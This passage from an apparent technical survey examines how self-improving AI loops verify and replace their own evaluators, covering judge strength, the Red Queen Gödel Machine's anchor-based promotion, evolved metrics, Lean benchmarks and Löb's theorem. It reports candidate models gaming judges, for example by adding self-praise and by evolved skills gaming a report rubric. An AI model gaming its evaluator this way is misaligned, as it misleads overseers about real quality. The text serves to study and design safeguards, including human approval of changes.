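Wang and Qi propose two preconditions for letting a system change itself without human approval. The system must keep a copy of the old version, so that it can undo a bad change without relying on the verifier that approved it. Someone must also have measured the verifier's strength and found it high enough. If either condition is unmet or unmeasured, a person must approve the change.

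They define strength as the Matthews correlation between the verifier's verdicts and those of a trusted reference. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for a verifier that always gives the same verdict. They tested a language-model judge on 80 customer-service conversations:

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Reference accepts | 30 | 8 |
| Reference rejects | 4 | 38 |

```
strength  =  (30·38 − 4·8) / √(34·46·38·42)  =  0.70
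```

In the numerator, one product multiplies the two counts of correct verdicts and the other multiplies the two counts of incorrect verdicts. The denominator contains the four row and column totals. A second verifier, which compared the agent's actions with a reference list, had almost the same strength, 0.67, but it accepted failures more often and rejected successes less often. It wrongly accepted 21% of failures and wrongly rejected 12% of successes, while the judge wrongly accepted 10% of failures and wrongly rejected 21% of successes. The difference is not significant with so few tasks, but Wang and Qi sensibly recommend a separate limit on false acceptances.

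Establishing such a limit takes more data than it seems to. All four of the judge's false acceptances came from one task, repeated four times. The upper bound on the false acceptance rate is 20% if we count conversations, but about 37% if we count tasks. To show that the rate is at most 5%, a designer would need about 59 different failed tasks with no false acceptances, because a judge with a 5% rate would achieve that by luck 4.8% of the time.

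A test that takes less work can catch a judge whose scores don't depend on the property it is supposed to measure. The tester removes that property from the input and checks whether the score changes. It reveals this fault in the training-data gate on Wang and Qi's platform, where data imbalance did not affect the score in 9 of 37 configurations. All nine used the smallest of three judge models, and imbalance did affect the scores of both larger models on identical inputs. A clearer prompt also fixed the problem. When it set a maximum score for data in which one source exceeded 50%, the gate stayed within that maximum in 30 of 30 runs, compared with none of 30 under the original wording.

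The experiments do not establish how strong a verifier has to be. Wang and Qi weakened a perfect verifier by flipping some of its verdicts and measured how much worse its chosen candidate was. The average loss rose from 0 to 6.7 percentage points as strength fell from 1 to 0, but the trend was not statistically significant, and confirming it would take about 220 test tasks instead of 20. Restoring a stored copy of the old version cannot take back what customers received while a change was live, and during that time the change altered the outcome of 17% of tasks beyond normal variation.

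A judge's measured strength also applies only to outputs like those in the test. Wang and Qi suggest labelling one set of conversations and having the judge rescore it after every change to the judge's model or settings. This would detect a change in the judge but could miss a change in the candidates, like the one that raised Gemma's false acceptances from 54% to over 75%. A loop that optimises against a judge therefore needs new labels for its latest and highest-scoring outputs, which are the most likely to be overrated.

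### Where learned judges have worked

Lin's gains on MathVista came entirely from a frozen judge's scores, and they held on questions the policy had never seen. The curves from 2022 also show a real improvement at first. Learned judges are therefore most useful for light selection, such as choosing among a handful of answers, and for ranking work that nobody optimised to score well with them.

When optimisation is stronger, designers can combine a judge with a fixed check. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) trains a model to predict what a software environment will return to an agent. The model could raise the judge's score by adding praise for its own prediction. Part of the reward therefore comes from a rule-based verifier, which checks the parts of the prediction that have one right answer and gives no credit for praise. The judge scores the rest, where no rule applies and praise could still raise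 the score.

Wang and Qi's platform can apply edits to prompts, tools and skills automatically if the verifier is strong enough. Changes to a model's weights need a person's approval because the only verifier available for them is a learned judge. The platform requires this approval even though it keeps the old weights.

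## Replacing an evaluator while the loop runs

If a loop retrains its evaluator on the candidates' outputs, the evaluator can drift along with them. A fixed evaluator doesn't drift, but it can stop being useful before the run ends. Several systems therefore change part of the evaluator during a run and check each change against a part that stays fixed.

### The case against a permanent evaluator

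Tests saturate when every good candidate gets full marks, and the scores then can't show which one is best. In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) had an agent write research papers for a model reviewer that never changed. By the end of the run, the reviewer accepted all 75 papers in the validation set, although only half of the human-written papers in the same dataset had an "accept" decision.

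A fixed test can also be too hard at the start. The first agent in the Lean experiments solved about half of the easiest problems and almost none of the hardest. If the benchmark had contained only hard problems, every early candidate would have failed, and the loop would have had no basis for selecting among them.

Many other tasks, such as writing reports, have no reliable metric at the start. The designer has to begin with a rough one, and freezing it preserves its mistakes for the whole run.

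A candidate can even change the conditions it works under. Suppose a new sorting routine beats the incumbent on short lists, and users respond to the extra speed by sending much longer lists, on which it is slower. The test was right about short lists, but the replacement has made things worse. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *When Better Gets Worse*, use the term *improvement fidelity* for how well measured improvements match improvements in deployment. Let V be the score on a cheap test, and let J be a version's real value in the world that results from deploying it:

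```
measured improvement  =  V(new) − V(old)
real improvement      =  J(new, world with new) − J(old, world with old)
```

Wang and colleagues compared how updates performed on a low-compute test and in deployment, using simulations of two poker games and a set of multi-agent games. In 51 of 90 decisions, each with a fixed list of possible updates, no update that ranked first on the low-compute test was among the best in deployment. In a separate test on one of the poker games, 2.5% of the updates that looked like improvements did harm when opponents adapted for one step, and 51.7% did harm when opponents adapted for eight.

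High average accuracy does not rule this out. Suppose 100 policies have real values spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the test scores them all correctly except for two neighbours, whose scores it swaps. Its average error is only about 0.0002. But if the loop proposes replacing the better neighbour with the worse one, the test approves the change.

As a remedy, Wang and colleagues use a limited number of realistic tests on the candidates whose results are most likely to change the decision. In a driving simulation with eight candidates and four realistic tests, the average loss from picking the wrong update was 0.0055, compared with 0.0435 when the candidates to test were chosen at random. Two earlier versions of the driving experiment showed no clear advantage at their main test budget, and all the evidence comes from simulations.

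These are good reasons to update a test, but not to let candidates edit it. In the driving simulation, the candidates could not control the realistic test, and the aim of performing well in deployment never changed.

### How the Red Queen Gödel Machine changes its judge

The Red Queen Gödel Machine takes its name from the biological idea that species must keep adapting because the species around them do. It extends the approach of HyperAgents. Each version in its archive is a workspace that contains agents for the task, a judge of their work, and a meta-agent that edits all of them. The loop can therefore rewrite the judge, but a rewritten judge has no influence on the scores until the runtime promotes it:

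1. The runtime freezes a copy of the current judge, which scores every candidate until the next checkpoint. This period is an *epoch*.
2. The loop edits workspaces as usual. Some edits produce new judges, which become challengers.
3. At the checkpoint, the runtime compares the current judge and the challengers on an *anchor*, a fixed set of cases with trusted answers, such as papers with known conference decisions.
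4. The judge with the highest anchor score takes over. In a tie, the current judge stays.
5. If the judge changes, the runtime discards every score that depended on the old one and recalculates the rankings. It keeps results that did not depend on the judge, such as those of executable tests.
6. The runtime freezes the new judge, and the next epoch begins.

The number of evaluations doubles from one checkpoint to the next, which limits the cost of recalculating. The anchor score is deliberately cautious:

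```
anchor score  =  5th percentile of Beta(1 + right answers, 1 + wrong answers)
```

A judge that gets 8 of 10 cases right scores 0.53, while one that gets 75 of 100 right scores 0.67. A challenger therefore rarely takes over because of a short lucky streak. Comparing many challengers on the same anchor still favours lucky ones, just as comparing many candidates on a fixed test does.

Discarding the old scores prevents a lenient judge from affecting the ranking after it is replaced. If the old judge accepted 90% of one writer's papers and the new judge accepts 30% of a better writer's, a ranking that combined their scores would rank the weaker writer higher. When Iacob and colleagues kept the old scores, the order of the candidates hardly changed after a replacement, and replacements eventually stopped. However, discarding scores leaves older candidates without a score from the new judge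 until the search returns to them.

The judges' quality depends on the anchor. Iacob and colleagues concede that a weak or biased anchor lets judges drift from one epoch to the next, while a good one keeps them accurate but limits them to the standard of quality it was built on.

### Results against tests and against model panels

The October 2026 version of the paper compares this design with a similar search whose evaluator stays fixed. Executable tests or human decisions scored some results, and panels of models scored the others. The figures for writing papers and proofs come from searches that used roughly similar resources, although the proof search with a changing judge used about 1.8 times as many tokens as the one with a fixed judge.

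| Task | Scored by | Changing judge | Fixed evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE, low reasoning effort | Executable tests | 82.1% | 75.0% |
| Polyglot | Executable tests | 71.7% | 69.9% |
| Reviewing papers | Human decisions | 84% | 88% |
| Writing papers | Four model reviewers | 38.8% accepted | 21.8% accepted |
| Writing proofs | Three model graders | 3.73 out of 7 | 3.73 out of 7 |

DeepSWE is a benchmark of long software-engineering tasks. Its tests already provide a score, and the judge adds a review of each patch. In one run of each design, the coder from the search with the changing judge solved 23 of the 28 held-out tasks (82.1%), and the baseline's solved 21 (75.0%). At high reasoning effort, the lead shrinks to one task. The search with the changing judge also used more tokens to reach its best coder, 587 million compared with 429 million for the baseline. On Polyglot, the difference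 is three tasks out of 166.

The judge's verdicts probably contributed little to the DeepSWE result. The runtime promoted three judges before the search produced the winning coder, and they accepted 93% to 100% of the patches that failed the tests. The last judge took over after that and accepted only 21% of failing patches, but also only 35% of passing ones. The coder may have benefited in other ways, since most edits affected code it shared with the reviewer.

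Human grades give some support to replacing the evaluator. In an ablation on 548 graded proofs, the full design's grader matched the human grade 67.3% of the time, versus 56.0% when the runtime never changed the evaluator. A control in which the grader's code evolved but a fixed evaluator guided the search reached 65.7%. The uncertainty intervals of all three overlap.

The largest gain is in writing papers, where only models judged the results. One of the four reviewers had evolved in the same run as the writer. The changing-judge writer keeps its advantage when that reviewer is excluded, with an average acceptance rate of 42.0% against 25.7% for the baseline. But the other three reviewers disagreed widely about the same papers, accepting 2%, 43% and 81% of those from the changing-judge writer. No person read the papers, so the higher average could mean that they are better or that they appeal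 more to language models.

With 88.0 million search tokens instead of 37.9 million, the design found a prover that scored 4.33 from a panel of three graders, one of which had evolved alongside it. With only the other two graders, the prover scored 4.03 and a human-designed pipeline for Olympiad problems scored 4.08.

Iacob and colleagues also used replacement to correct a bias. The baseline's reviewer accepted AI-written papers at 1.42 to 1.91 times the rate of human-written ones. After each replacement, the runtime collected the AI-written papers that the old reviewer had accepted, and a quarter of each new reviewer's score depended on rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted 32% of human papers and about 30% of AI papers, but its accuracy on human decisions was 80%, compared with 88% for the baseline's reviewer. Equal acceptance rates are a sensible target only if the two groups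 of papers are equally good, which nobody checked. The scoring rule also rewarded reviewers for rejecting any good papers in the collection.

### Ten reference items and a hidden anchor

Many projects lack the resources to collect an anchor of 100 human decisions. In *Who Grades the Grader?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) start with ten reference items. Their metric combines small detectors, each of which checks an output for one flaw. One loop evolves the combination to agree with the ten items and, on unlabelled outputs, with a consensus. A second loop uses the metric to improve the agent's skills. A separate audit checks the metric against another anchor, which the search never reads.

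The second anchor is necessary because ten items are easy to fit by chance. If each item were labeled "good" or "bad", a random metric would match all ten labels about once in 1,024 tries, so a search through thousands of combinations could easily find several that match.

Zhang and colleagues compared the improvement from using their evolved metric with the improvement from using an accurate one. For example, if the skill loop improved an agent by 10 points with the true score and by 9 points with the evolved metric, the evolved metric would retain 90% of the gain. Across code generation, database queries and report writing, it retained between 88% and 110%. A figure above 100% does not necessarily mean that the evolved metric was better than the true score, because chance could produce it and some comparisons used the best available rubric where no true score existed.

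When the researchers removed the protections based on the anchor, the metric no longer detected anything useful. Even with the protections, some evolved skills gamed the rubric for reports, and an independent judge caught them. The researchers repaired the rubric by adding one detector, after which another judge preferred the new reports to the original agent's in 77% of the pairs where it chose a winner. That figure again depends on a model's judgment, whereas the results on code can rely on tests.

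The Red Queen Gödel Machine uses its main anchor of trusted cases to promote judges, so each promotion makes the anchor less independent. In *Who Grades the Grader?*, the second anchor plays no part in the search, so it can reveal a metric that fits only the ten reference items.

### Changing the tasks and keeping the verifier

Lean can check whether a proof is correct, so Li and colleagues did not need to evolve a judge. Their trusted runtime keeps Lean fixed and changes only the difficulty of the theorems. The active benchmark has 76 tasks from three levels: simple lemmas, competition problems, and problems from the Putnam, a harder university competition.

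After each generation, the runtime updates the benchmark if the champion, the generation's best agent, has solved more than 30% of it. The runtime can then replace up to six tasks that every agent in the generation solved. If the champion has solved at least 70% of a level, the runtime replaces tasks from that level with tasks from the next one. Otherwise, it uses new tasks from the same level. The runtime counts each new task as unsolved when calculating these percentages, so a few hard additions bring the champion back below 70% and slow the increase in difficulty.

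Raw scores then fall even if the agents do not get worse. To compensate, the runtime tests the champion on the new benchmark and updates a difficulty coefficient, c, which starts at 1. If the champion's score falls from 0.39 to 0.32:

```
new c  =  old c × (score on old tasks) / (score on new tasks)
       =  1 × 0.39 / 0.32
       =  1.22

adjusted score  =  raw score × c
```

The champion's adjusted score is 0.32 × 1.22 = 0.39, the same as before. Another agent that scores 0.40 on the new tasks gets 0.49. (To avoid extreme values, the formula never divides by less than 0.1.)

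This adjustment relies on a single agent. A second agent might also have scored 0.39 on the old tasks but only 0.20 on the new ones because it has different strengths. Its adjusted score would be 0.24, although it is still as good at the old tasks. The champion's old score is also likely to include some luck, since the loop chose it for that score. If its true rate was 0.36, its score would tend to fall on new tasks of equal difficulty, and c would rise to 1.08 even though the tasks were no harder. Such errors multiply with each update, and c rose to 3.17 over the run.

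The published results suggest that the adjusted scores were not comparable. One agent from generation 2 had a raw score of 0.618 when c was 1.11, and the champion of generation 9 had a raw score of 0.329 when c was 2.07. Their adjusted scores were almost equal, at 0.69 and 0.68, even though the earlier agent solved 38.9% of a held-out set of 244 competition problems and the later one only 11.9%, slightly less than the initial agent. The held-out set covers only one of the three levels, so the later agent may have been better at other tasks.

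The held-out set gives the only direct comparison between the changing benchmark and a fixed one:

| Agent | Held-out problems solved |
|---|---|
| Initial agent | 12.7% |
| Best agent tested, fixed benchmark | 32.0% |
| Best agent tested, changing benchmark | 45.1% |

Li and colleagues tested nine agents from the changing-benchmark run, including the initial one, but only two from the baseline, so the changing benchmark had more chances to produce a high figure. An untested baseline agent might have beaten 32.0%, especially since training scores predicted held-out results poorly.

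The timing also weakens the case that harder tasks caused the improvement. The agent that solved 38.9% appeared in generation 2, when the benchmark had hardly changed. About half of the final lead over the baseline therefore existed before the tasks became much harder. Each design had only one run, so ordinary variation could account for this early lead. Li and colleagues argue that agents on a fixed benchmark faced little pressure to broaden their abilities once they had mastered its tasks. That is plausible, but confirming it would require repeated runs with the same number of agents tested in each.

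### Approval by proof

An anchor tests a new evaluator on a sample of cases, whereas a proof could cover every case. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, described in 2003, relies entirely on proofs. It starts with a utility function and axioms that describe its hardware, environment and code. Part of that code searches for proofs. The machine rewrites itself only when it proves that switching to the new code immediately has a higher expected utility than continuing to search. In principle, it can also replace the proof searcher, the component that approves its changes.

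A theorem that Martin Löb proved in 1955 limits this kind of approval. Let T be a consistent proof system that can express basic arithmetic and reason about its own proofs. For any statement S:

```
If T proves  "if T proves S, then S is true",
then T proves S.
```

Suppose the current verifier allows an action only if T proves that the action is safe, and its proposed successor will use T in the same way. To certify the successor for all actions, the current verifier would need a proof in T that every action T proves safe is in fact safe. By Löb's theorem, T would then prove that every action is safe, including the dangerous ones. A sound T therefore cannot prove this general statement, even though it is true.

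The verifier can still check the proof for any single action, but it cannot use this general argument to approve in advance everything an equally strong successor will accept. It may be able to certify a successor with a weaker proof system, but that successor would need a still weaker one for its own replacement, so the proof systems would weaken with each replacement. The self-compiling compiler avoids the problem because its correctness theorem is not about what T proves.

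The suggester-verifier design of Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar separates the intelligent part of a system from the part that approves its actions. A suggester of any complexity proposes an action, such as replacing the system's own program, and supplies a proof that the action meets the required standard. A small verifier checks the proof. If the check fails, the system takes a default action. As in proof-carrying code, the suggester never has to be trustworthy, and it can improve without limit.

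Löb's obstacle applies again when the suggester proposes a new verifier. In *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* (2015), Fallenstein and Kumar gave the proof assistant HOL4 a way to infer S from "HOL proves S". The method requires assuming the existence of a large cardinal, an infinity so large that the usual axioms of set theory cannot prove it exists. Extending the method to systems that replace themselves required an infinite hierarchy of such assumptions. The extra assumptions therefore have to come from outside the original proof system.

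None of the evolutionary loops described so far approves a new evaluator this way. A proof would need a formal specification, which a judge of research papers doesn't have.

### What each design keeps fixed

| Design | What can change | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Red Queen Gödel Machine | The agents, the judge and the code that edits them | The anchor, the promotion rule and the scoring harness |
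| *Who Grades the Grader?* | The agent's skills and the metric | The ten reference items and the hidden anchor |
| Lean agents | The agents and the active tasks | Lean, the update rules, the pool of problems and the held-out set |
| Gödel machine | Any of its code, after a proof | The hardware, and the axioms and utility function that justify the first rewrite |
| Suggester-verifier | The suggester, and the verifier if a proof supports the change | The logic and the extra assumptions behind the proofs |

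### A procedure for changing an evaluator

The procedure below combines safeguards from these designs with those for learned judges and reused tests. None of the experiments tested the whole sequence.

1. **Authorise the change from outside the loop.** The loop may propose a new evaluator but must not install it. A fixed promotion rule can approve a routine change that the anchor covers. A change to the goal, the anchor or the promotion rule needs a named person, who writes down the reason before seeing which candidates would benefit.
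2. **Pause the loop and save a copy.** The copy should include the old evaluator, the incumbent and all the scores, so that the operator can undo the change.
3. **Test both evaluators on an anchor that the search has not used.** The anchor should include known bad outputs and newly labelled examples of the highest-scoring recent work. The operator sets a limit on false acceptances in advance and rejects a new evaluator that exceeds it, even if its overall accuracy is higher.
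4. **Score the same candidates with both evaluators.** The operator reruns the incumbent, the other leading candidates and a random sample from the archive several times. A person examines the largest changes in rank.
5. **Switch every comparison at once.** From then on, the runtime ranks candidates only on scores from the new evaluator. It keeps the old scores in the log, labelled with the evaluator's version.
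6. **Keep one final test unchanged.** The loop never sees this test, and the operator uses it only to report progress at the end of the run.

*Self-Evolving Coding Agents: From Digital Programs to Physical-World Intelligence*, by Hongcheng Gao, Jingjing Zhou and colleagues, describes HexaAnything, a robot-control system that uses a similar series of checks for smaller changes. The loop may revise its tools and the conditions that mark progress on a task, but each edit must pass static checks, regression tests and an official evaluator.

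Step 4 matters because no single conversion factor may fit every candidate. Suppose the operator of the sorting loop replaces a test on short lists with one on long lists, and both routines sort every list correctly:

| Routine | Short lists | Long lists |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbent | 25 ms | 900 ms |
| Candidate | 30 ms | 400 ms |

The incumbent takes 36 times as long on the new test as on the old one. Dividing the candidate's 400 milliseconds by 36 gives an estimate of about 11 milliseconds for the old test, but it actually took 30. The operator should report both columns and, if users now send long lists, use the second column to choose between the routines.
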